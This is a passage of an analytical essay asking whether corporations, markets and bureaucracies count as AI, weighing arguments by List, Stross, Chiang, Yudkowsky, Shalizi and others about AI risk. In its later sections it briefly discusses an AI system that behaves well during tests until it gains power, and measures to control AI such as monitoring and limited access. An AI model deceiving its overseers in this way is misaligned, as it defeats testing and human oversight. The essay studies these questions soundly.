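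The remedies belong to medicine and public health. Doctors can prescribe fewer antibiotics, combine drugs, isolate patients with resistant infections and vaccinate, and laboratories can track which strains are spreading. Most of these measures work by changing which variants reproduce or by reducing the number of organisms subject to selection. Natural selection has no code to inspect and no developer or operator to negotiate with or license, so a law on AI that used the broad definition would have no one to regulate in this case.

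## The business corporation as an artificial intelligence

Unlike natural selection, a business corporation has directors, a registered address and a bank account, so a law can bind it and a court can fine it. It can also plan, because its managers can foresee a failure and avoid it. The obvious reason to exclude it from "AI" is that it consists largely of people, but some computer scientists, philosophers and novelists think this is a poor reason.

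### A company as an agent

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, builds his case from Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent as something that perceives and acts. A supermarket chain, for example, perceives through its tills, stock counts and customer complaints. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but Kuipers places most of a company's knowledge in its employees' minds and skills, including the unwritten habits that make up its culture. Some of its inferences follow fixed procedures, such as a rule to order more milk when stocks run low. Others begin when an employee proposes something, such as a new shop, and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts on it. The chain then acts by buying property, signing contracts and suing people in its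 own name.

Kuipers argues that a corporation can be a separate agent from the people who founded it, though he concedes that a tiny company is indistinguishable from its founders. His example is Apple, which forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers thinks this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. We can describe the event as a power struggle among managers, but Kuipers says we can also describe it as the way a corporation makes a decision, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neurons become active.

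The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers and directors who outvoted him. A chess club can also expel its founder without being anything more than its members. A more convincing example would be a company making a decision that none of its members agrees with.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote the 2011 book *Group Agency*, have worked on how this can happen. Suppose a board has agreed to build a factory if, and only if, demand is high enough, the site is safe and a bank will lend the money. The three directors hold these opinions:

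| | Demand is high enough | The site is safe | A bank will lend | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three conditions and follows its rule, the company builds a factory that every director opposes. If it votes only on the factory, it doesn't build, but a majority of directors still accept each of the conditions meant to settle the matter. A group that has to be consistent therefore can't adopt the majority opinion on every question. Real directors would probably notice the problem and change a vote, so the example shows only that a company's position can differ from that of all its members, not how often it does.

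*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent has beliefs, or states that represent how things are; desires or goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and the ability to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. List argues that companies really meet these conditions, and that talk of what Microsoft intends is more than shorthand for what its managers intend. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as rational actors, and if our best theories need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think that the property is real. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street fail this test, as do workers on strike, because their individual aims explain what they do.

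However, economists may treat firms as rational only for convenience, as physicists treat planets as points. Such a simplification would be weaker evidence than List's argument requires. The philosophical debate is still open. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with an evolutionary account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, that starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions.

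If List is right, we can regard a company as a special case of AI whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic. The narrow definition excludes companies, but they fit the broad definition much better than natural selection does. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and a company that changes its prices when a tax changes meets that standard. A company that compares investment plans by their forecast profit even meets the strict test in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an internal search guided by a stored objective.

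### Two conclusions from one comparison

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross brought the idea to a wider audience in December 2017, in a keynote to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Stross compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into them. A brewery and a carmaker have different official goals, but both pursue revenue because they need it to survive. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means.

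In the same month another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay that discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is meant to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang (2017) observes that this machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but in his view capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to replace their own judgement with whatever the market decides.

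Some people conclude from such comparisons that corporations are the real danger, and others that superintelligence would be no worse than what we already live with, but these two conclusions need different evidence.

Anyone who calls corporations the *real* danger is also claiming that AI is less dangerous. Stross describes carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars, but AI could still be more dangerous. Chiang does give reasons to doubt the danger from AI. He considers superintelligence so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine it as a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems. He suggests that technology billionaires picture a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves.

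Scott Alexander, the blogger who named the noncentral fallacy, replied a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He agrees that companies and future AI are both non-human optimisers and will resemble each other in some ways, but denies that this is evidence against AI risk. He notes that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He adds that the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

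Several readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism rather than AI. They are right about his main subject. But Chiang also says that billionaires' fears of AI, though probably sincere, need not reflect a real threat, and his explanation of where those fears come from cannot settle whether the threat is real. He also relied partly on the limits of AI in 2017, pointing out that the methods behind the best Go program were no help to a robot cooking eggs. Those limits are much less reassuring now that the leading models are general-purpose.

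The title of a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, expresses the opposite mood. The post argues that organisations already have superhuman intelligence and already work to increase it. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, had objected that no organisation is better than people at everything, from composing music to proving theorems. The post answers that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require, and an oil company doesn't need to compose music. But it ends by warning about organisations whose motives are unlike human ones, so the same premise can support alarm about companies as easily as calm about software. Calm about software also requires assuming that advanced software would have no dangerous ability that companies lack.

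### What a larger staff can and cannot do

Yudkowsky tested that premise in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital that compares companies with advanced AI one ability at a time. Companies far exceed any individual at work that many people can do in parallel. For example, no single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. When work can't be divided this way, a company is about as good as its best employee. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it would have chosen its strongest player and lost to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

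Kasparov's win is only weak evidence about companies, which can pick their experts and give them authority instead of holding a vote. Experiments on small groups are more favourable to group problem-solving. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, apparently in part because members caught one another's mistakes. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These results support the idea that a few people solve problems better than one, but they provide little evidence about organisations of ten thousand people.

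Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three possible forms of superhuman mind. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice. Companies come closest to the collective form, though Bostrom reserves even that term for systems that vastly outperform any existing today across many general domains. AISafety.info, an introductory site, notes that a company can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

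Speed may matter most for outside control. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, digital minds could have components ten million times as fast as neurons. The guide also explains why companies can seem quick when they are not. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but managers worked out the procedures for theft months or years earlier. More staff can get more thinking done in a year, but they cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. A program that thought only a thousand times as fast as a person would get through 8,000 hours of thought, or about four years of full-time work, during a regulator's eight-hour day.

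A company also has little power to improve the minds it depends on. Yudkowsky points out that very few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers. A program could rewrite its own algorithms and run copies of itself that share its goals and knowledge, whereas a company that doubles in size has to recruit strangers, train them and get them to cooperate. *Intelligence explosion in organizations* replies that companies do improve themselves, by buying computers and paying for AI research. That is true, but the improvement comes from technical systems, so it doesn't show what an organisation of people can do by itself.

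Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a simple model of why numbers are a poor substitute for quality. A company asks each employee for a plan and carries out the best one. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of plans score between 80 and 120. If the plans are independent, the best one will on average have these scores:

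| Number of plans | Standard deviations above average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 197 |
| 8,000,000,000 (one from every person on Earth) | 6.41 | 228 |

The first hundredfold increase in staff adds 50 points, the next adds 27 and the one after that adds 20. The gains shrink because very good plans become rare so quickly. The best of n plans lies near the score that only one plan in n exceeds. For large n, this is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, which grows slowly. The formula gives 5.3 for a million plans, which is a little high. A program whose *ordinary* plan scored 200 would beat the company with a million employees more often than not.

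Real companies would do worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. Colleagues have similar training and information, so their plans have similar faults. If these shared influences account for half of the variance in quality, the best of a million plans is only about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, about as good as the best of two thousand independent plans. Managers also judge plans imperfectly. If the correlation between their ratings and true quality is 0.5, the plan they choose from a million will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, slightly worse than the plan a perfect judge would choose from a hundred.

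Miles's example of an idea that people could not recognise as good is the 37th move the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to a commentator but turned out to be crucial to AlphaGo's victory. If a company had been playing instead, an employee might have suggested the move, but the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it.

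The model assumes a bell curve, and other assumptions would favour large companies more. The value of inventions, for example, seems to have a much longer tail, with a few worth more than all the rest combined. For some distributions of that kind, the value of the best of n ideas grows with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many people would find something ten times as good. Engineers at Boeing also improve different parts of the same design, rather than each submitting a complete airliner for the company to choose from. One of AISafety.info's readers suggested that a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could imitate a single greater mind. The model doesn't rule this out, but such a mind would still have to wait for people to finish each step.

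### The corporation and the argument for AI risk

Large companies meet the premise about capability when they face individuals. They have lawyers, money and no fixed lifespan, and Kuipers notes that companies such as Exxon negotiate with governments as equals. Companies meet the premise less clearly against a large government or rivals of their own size. They also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A share price can jump when a company dismisses its chief executive, because investors had recognised for years that the company was doing badly. An amateur could never correct a modern chess program's moves in this way.

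The premise about goals might seem to suit a company even better than a person. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may be closer to the rational agent of economic theory than any human. People often add that the law requires directors to put profit above everything else, a claim Kuipers examined.

Some American court decisions point that way. Henry Ford wanted to keep most of his company's profits in the business and charge less for cars, and two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. It made the company pay a large dividend but let Ford keep expanding the business. In 2010 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of the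 value of its shares, some of which eBay owned.

Other rules give directors more freedom. Courts presume that directors act in their company's best interests, so anyone who challenges a decision must prove otherwise. In *Unocal* (1985), Delaware's supreme court let directors fighting a hostile takeover consider its effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community. But in *Revlon*, a year later, it held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, directors must get the highest price for shareholders. Kuipers concluded that under the law as it stood in 2012, directors could take other people's interests into account if they could justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company that owns buildings on the coast could spend money on fighting climate change. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered another legal form, the public benefit corporation, whose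 directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in the charter.

The law therefore does not give companies a single goal, and their behaviour doesn't suggest one either. Stross lists several aims that one company can pursue at once, including its official purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. An executive who fears personal prosecution may also pass up a profit for the company. But the premise requires only consistency, and competition provides much of it, because a company that neglects revenue for long enough goes bankrupt.

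A company's aims can differ from what people want, even when everyone who works there knows what that is. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose employees know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline but have no incentive to act on this. Tobacco companies are a deadlier example. Yudkowsky argues that this divergence has a limit, because directors, employees and shareholders are human and would object to being turned into paperclips. This is a good reason to expect that no board will knowingly choose to kill everyone. The argument is less reassuring about slow harms with many causes, such as climate change, because no single decision visibly endangers the people who make it.

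The evidence that corporations protect themselves is mixed. Kuipers thinks that competition gives companies a drive to survive, because those that fail to protect their wealth disappear. Companies lobby for favourable laws and adopt "poison pills", which make a hostile takeover extremely expensive. But few employees would do anything to save their employer, and many would just look for another job. In some circumstances, the *Revlon* rule obliges directors to sell the company to the highest bidder, even if that bidder intends to break it up. Stross himself reports that the typical lifespan of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, although many of those that disappear merge with others.

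Outside checks on companies often work badly. Stross describes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, citing Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who became head of the US communications regulator. Laws can also come too late. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until 2017, eight years after the company began. By then Uber had spread around the world and used subsidies to drive competitors out of business.

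These are mostly failures to stop a company in time to prevent harm, and they fall well short of the permanent loss of control predicted in the argument for AI risk. The court eventually ruled on Uber, and regulators eventually made carmakers fit seat belts. Companies face governments, rivals, trading partners and voters, all of whom think at least as fast as the company does. If a company takes eight years to restrain, these opponents have eight years to respond. Yudkowsky adds that the law can punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to others.

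### Harm without superior intelligence

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a company can do enormous damage without a superhuman mind. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List discusses the disaster as an example of a responsibility gap, in which an organisation does something we would blame a person for, but the blame its individual members deserve adds up to less than the act warrants.

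This reply is correct, so the Arbital comparison cannot be used to rank present dangers. A badly run ferry can kill people whether or not its owners are good at Go. But the reply doesn't support the view that superintelligence would be no worse. Companies have done harm at human speed and among opponents of similar ability, and advanced software might have neither limitation.

Other areas of law already provide remedies against companies. Regulators can break up a monopoly under competition law, safety rules can require seat belts, and prosecutors can charge directors with crimes. Calling a supermarket chain an AI would give a judge no new power over it. If a legislature did put companies under an AI law, many of the usual requirements would make little sense for them. For example, nobody can run a company through thousands of test situations, as a developer can with a new model before releasing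 it.

The experience of regulating companies may still be useful for AI. AI Impacts proposes studying past attempts to constrain powerful institutions, and asks whether the methods that worked would keep working as an institution became more intelligent, or worked only by making it less capable. Some of those methods depend on the people inside the institution. The threat of prison restrains a company because its directors fear prison. It can't restrain a program in this way, though it can restrain the program's developer. Regulatory capture could happen with AI for much the same reason as it did with telephones, since many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that sell it.

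List concludes from the ferry case that courts can close a responsibility gap by holding the company itself responsible and taking its assets or its permission to operate. He expects similar gaps when an autonomous system causes harm even though its makers, owners and operators were all careful. He therefore proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to respond to moral reasons or some person or organisation has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because the requirement would be hard to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

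## Markets and bureaucracies as AI, and language models as institutions

Some writers count markets and government bureaucracies as kinds of AI because both turn more information than any person could absorb into decisions that affect people's lives. They include markets even though a market has no directors or staff and consists only of people and companies trading for their own reasons. Other writers argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are less like minds than like markets, libraries and ministries.

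### How a market finds a price

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic account of what markets do with information. Hayek observed that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind knew everybody's wants and every available resource. But much of the useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will soon be gone. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality.

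Prices give people enough information to act on. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because either a source of tin has failed or somebody has found a new use for it, and it doesn't matter which. Tens of thousands of people who don't know the cause use less tin, and demand spreads to its substitutes, then to the substitutes for those. Hayek thought it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications, though he added that the adjustments are probably never perfect.

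A small example shows in what sense this is optimisation. Suppose that when the price of some good is p, buyers want 100 − p units and sellers offer p units. At a price of 20, buyers want 80 units but sellers offer only 20. Sellers who keep running out will charge more, so suppose that in each round the price rises by a quarter of the shortage:

new price = old price + ¼ × (units wanted − units offered)

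The surplus from trade is what the goods are worth to their buyers minus what they cost the sellers to make. If the buyers who value the goods most and the sellers with the lowest costs trade first, trading q units produces a surplus of 100q − q², which buyers and sellers share.

| Price | Units wanted | Units offered | Surplus | Surplus minus pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
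| 35 | 65 | 35 | 2,275 | 1,575 |
| 42.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 2,444 | 1,594 |
| 46.25 | 53.75 | 46.25 | 2,486 | 1,561 |
| 50 (where it settles) | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Each round moves the price half the remaining distance to 50, where the surplus is largest. If a rumour pushes the price up to 80, it comes back down through 65 and 57.5. Nobody in this market has calculated the surplus or tried to increase it. Buyers know what the good is worth to them, sellers know their costs, and the rule for changing the price uses only the shortage. A market therefore passes the tests for an optimiser that are based on results, but fails those that require a stored objective. The price may also never settle at 50. If sellers raised it by the whole shortage instead of a quarter of it, the price would jump back and forth between 20 and 80 forever.

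The last column of the table accounts for river pollution. Suppose that making each unit does 20 worth of damage to people downstream, who neither buy nor sell the good. The net benefit to everyone is then 80q − q², which is highest at 40 units, where it comes to 1,600. The market passes that point between its second and third prices and settles at 50 units, where the net benefit is only 1,500. The last rounds make the traders slightly better off but leave people as a whole worse off. Nobody chose this result or wanted a dirty river. Inspecting the market would not reveal a mistaken goal either, because the market contains no representation of a goal, only a price that responds to shortages.

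### Could a planner do the sum instead?

A planner could choose the goal openly, count the damage to the river and compute the best quantities. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked whether that could ever have worked for a whole economy. His essay starts from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan by mathematics. Their method was linear programming, in which the planner picks a quantity of every good to maximise a weighted total without using more cotton, machine time or labour than there is.

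The calculation is enormous. By one estimate, the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed a computer that could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations, that makes 12 billion variables. The number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large would take about 30 billion times as long, and 30 billion seconds is about a thousand years. Computing only the right prices, and leaving firms to trade at them, is no easier by any known method.

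The thousand-year estimate depends on the algorithm. In 2019 computer scientists proved that an exponent of about 2.4 is enough, which on paper reduces the time to about five months. This fits Shalizi's reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), in which he calls the difficulties a matter of "scale, not principle" and expects planners to manage larger problems as computers improve.

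The planner could also divide the problem among many computers, each solving its own part and ignoring the effects on the others. Shalizi points out that each computer would then closely resemble a firm, and the mismatches between their solutions the disorder of a market. On this view, an economy of firms results from dividing an optimisation problem that is too large to solve whole into parts that people can handle. This is probably the best reason to describe markets and software in the same terms.

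Somebody has to choose the weights, such as how many towels a nappy is worth, and faster computers don't help with that. A firm can compare towels and nappies by profit, but profit is a claim on what other people produce, and it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself. No planner, voter or dictator has real preferences about millions of goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, and every detail involves a further choice of values. Even a plan that everyone had approved might disappoint them, since people often misjudge what they want. Markets have weights too, because they respond only to wants that people can pay for, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger.

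Bureaucracies often use a number to stand for a goal, and officials then pursue the number. In his 2014 review of *Red Plenty*, Scott Alexander notes that a Soviet manager judged by output did better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones, though Alexander considered poor allocation the more serious problem. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe a much worse case in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

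Much of what officials do is not optimisation even in this crude sense. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi draw on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and AI. One of Simon's examples is the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. There is no formula for weighing one aim against the other, so people at every level of such an agency bargain and revise their aims as they go. A ministry that works this way fits the broad definition of AI worse than a market does. A ministry fits the definition best when a ruler has told it to raise a single figure, but its figures are also least trustworthy then.

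### Moloch, shoggoths and slow AI

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is one source of the idea that competition is a kind of alien optimiser. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But an owner who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so every owner has a reason to do it, and the lake fills with waste again. The polluters here harm themselves, unlike in the river example, where the harm fell on people downstream who had no say in the market.

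Alexander names such traps after Moloch, the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He hopes that a superintelligence with human values might be strong enough to stop the competition, and fears that one without them would make things far worse. He does not conclude that AI is nothing new, and his argument needs separate words for markets and AI because he wants to know whether AI could rescue us from markets.

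By 2023, AI researchers were joking that a language model is a shoggoth in a friendly mask, after the huge, shapeless creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Farrell and Shalizi replied in an essay in *The Economist* that year that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi had made a similar point in 2012, writing that everyone confronts the market as an "autonomous and deeply alien force" and that a bureaucracy, or even a democracy, can be just as much of a "cold monster".

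In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies, democracies, ideologies, corporations and professions "slow-AI" systems. All process information and coordinate people on a scale that no individual could manage, and all can terrify those "caught in their gears". He grants that they are not AI in the sense of silicon and neural networks.

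DeLong's examples of harm include the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust, the American army's use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, and a financial system that turned homes into tradable slices of debt. These went wrong in different ways. The officials who organised the Holocaust carried out what their leaders wanted, so the evil lay in the goal. In Vietnam, people also chose the goal, but the body count was a bad measure of it. The financial system was closer to the river example, in which nobody chose the outcome. Better measurement might have helped in Vietnam, but it would have made the Holocaust more deadly. The label "slow-AI" fits all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

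DeLong also says that the new shoggoths are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. This is a large concession, because the argument for AI risk depends on speed and autonomy, which the word "slow" leaves out.

### Markets and the argument for AI risk

Markets count as AI only under the broad definition. Of the five premises, they only partly satisfy the one about capability. They allocate goods from bread to computing time better than any planner has, but allocation is only one kind of task. The people in a market, rather than the market itself, invent things like vaccines. Markets also allocate badly when a cost such as pollution has no price.

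The price in the example returns to 50 after a disturbance, much as if 50 were a goal, but 50 is only the price at which this year's buyers and sellers balance. If incomes change, the balancing price changes too, and the market does nothing to preserve the old one. Only the traders plan ahead, and they do so for their own benefit.

In *Central planning is intractable*, a LessWrong thread about Shalizi's essay, one participant suggests that the financial system is friendly if it moves resources from things people would not want on reflection to things they would, and unfriendly if it does the reverse. Real markets do both. The rise in the price of tin directs the metal to where people need it most, while the price of the polluting good draws too much labour into making it.

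A market can't foresee its own closure and so can't plan to prevent it, but it can still be hard to suppress. Suppose a government fixes the price in the example at 20. Sellers offer 20 units, and if the keenest buyers get them, the next keenest would pay almost 80 for another. That unit costs a little over 20 to make, so anyone who secretly makes and sells it can gain nearly 60. The price control creates this reward. Antibiotics similarly give resistant bacteria an advantage, though illegal sellers, unlike bacteria, can plan. Companies that profit from the existing rules can also lobby to keep them, but that relies on the companies' foresight.

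Outside checks often work well on a single market. A tax of 20 on each unit of the polluting good would make buyers pay 60 and leave sellers with 40. Buyers would then want 40 units and sellers would offer 40, which is the best quantity. The government needs to know how much damage each unit does, but not what each of the thousands of traders would pay or accept. Getting governments to agree is harder. A country that taxes carbon emissions while its neighbours don't is like the one fish farmer who keeps the filter on.

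Markets therefore fully satisfy only the premise about mismatch. The remedies are taxes, pollution limits, public services and a fairer distribution of money, all of which governments had before markets were described as AI. Shalizi advises finding out how each of the powers we have created is hurting us and using them to check one another, which sometimes means relying on markets more and sometimes less. This advice is sensible for powers that cannot anticipate a check and prepare for it.

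### Language models as libraries, markets and tools

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell and Shalizi, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, make the comparison in the other direction. They argue that we should not think of language models mainly as intelligent agents. People have long relied on devices that compress what many others know. A price summarises countless facts about production, an election result summarises opinions, and a library catalogue summarises books, all with some loss of information. A language model does the same with a vast body of human writing, and then lets people rearrange it, for example by turning an ornate passage into plain language.

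On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings trained the model. The interface creates the sense of talking to somebody. Farrell and colleagues compare chatbots with Hercules and Peter Rabbit, characters people use to pass on what they know while aware that the characters aren't real. They describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world and sets itself new goals. They thought existing systems were very far from doing this as people do, but saw no reason in principle why a future one could not.

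Two years earlier, the technology writer Tom Slee asked a similar question in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), a set of unfinished notes. Slee objects to picturing AI as an organism and suggests corporations and ant colonies as alternatives. A colony farms, builds roads and fights wars, although no ant decides that it should and the queen only lays eggs. Slee uses this to argue that there is no single "I" behind what a language model writes. But Slee also describes the colony as an agent that pursues its interests, so the lack of a single self inside a program is not much reassurance that the program won't act as an agent too.

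*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet and calls it a tool that people can and should keep under control. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to have markedly different effects from electricity, but both groups think it is misleading to picture AI as a new species.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, not intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. If AI is another tool, people who use it will become more capable too. Society can also limit a system's power without making its goals perfect. An operator can give it access only to the files it needs, have simpler programs monitor it, and make its actions reversible.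 One precedent they cite is the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

Unlike DeLong, who changes what the term "AI" covers, these writers are all discussing systems that the narrow definition already counts as AI. They change what we compare those systems with, and so which dangers we look for first.

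Calling markets and ministries AI draws attention to unintended harms that are already happening, such as pollution and falsified statistics. But it also distracts from abilities that older institutions lack, such as copying themselves in minutes or behaving well only during a test.

Treating language models as social technologies first raises questions about power and money. Farrell and colleagues ask whether the models will make culture more uniform, who will lose their jobs, and whether the few companies that own the models will keep the profits from what millions of people wrote. Farrell and Shalizi add that some people may lose out without being able to explain how. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain dealers sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could buy cheap wheat and mix in just enough good wheat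 to reach a higher grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how. People whom a model misclassifies may find it even harder, because the model's categories may not correspond to anything they can name.

The same comparison suggests remedies. Editors, peer review and libel laws developed around print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators around markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that none of these appeared without people campaigning for it. The comparison leaves out the possibility that a system might, unlike a library, pursue an aim of its own against the people running it.

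Narayanan and Kapoor discuss that possibility, but they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider. They give more weight to inequality, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They argue that a company would discover that a system took its orders too literally long before trusting it with anything important. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would be sent straight back to its designers. This is convincing for a robot that makes the mistake openly, but a system that behaves well until it has power would pass the early tests. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", which developers can work on partly with the help of AI.

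Viewing AI as an agent also leads people to overlook some questions. A researcher who studies only whether a model will seize power may never ask who wrote its training text or who owns it.

### When the models act

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that the leading models of 2026 can carry out tasks as well as produce text for someone to read, which a library catalogue cannot do. A developer can connect a model to files and tools, give it a task and leave it to write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. Working this way, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

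Farrell's first answer came before most of this progress. In August 2025, as quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), he granted that the models had "certainly improved on various metrics" but kept to his view. He added that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of AGI. Altman's change of tone is some evidence of how he wanted to present the company, but little evidence of what the models could do.

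Farrell and Shalizi went further in May 2026, calling it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They say that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", since optimisation happens during training, when another program adjusts the model's parameters. They also cite a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues as evidence that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they keep reasoning, and that making them larger doesn't readily solve the problem.

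The point about optimisation may hold for a model that produces one answer, but it doesn't hold for the larger system that contains the model. A coding agent that proposes a change, runs tests and keeps trying until they all pass is searching among possible programs for one that meets a stated standard. This is optimisation under almost any definition that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed, including some that exclude markets. The evidence about incoherence is more relevant to risk. A system that loses track of its aim is unlikely to carry out a long plan against its operators, though it may cause many accidents. But models now complete much longer tasks than when Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025, so they can evidently keep to one aim for longer.

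The argument from resemblance also has a gap, because a language model could be a social technology and still be an agent. A company is a bureaucracy that compresses information and depends on the work of many people, and List gives good reasons to think that it has goals and pursues them. Farrell and Shalizi would reply that markets and bureaucracies lack intentionality and that people only talk as though they had it. That is plausible for markets, but List disputes it for companies.

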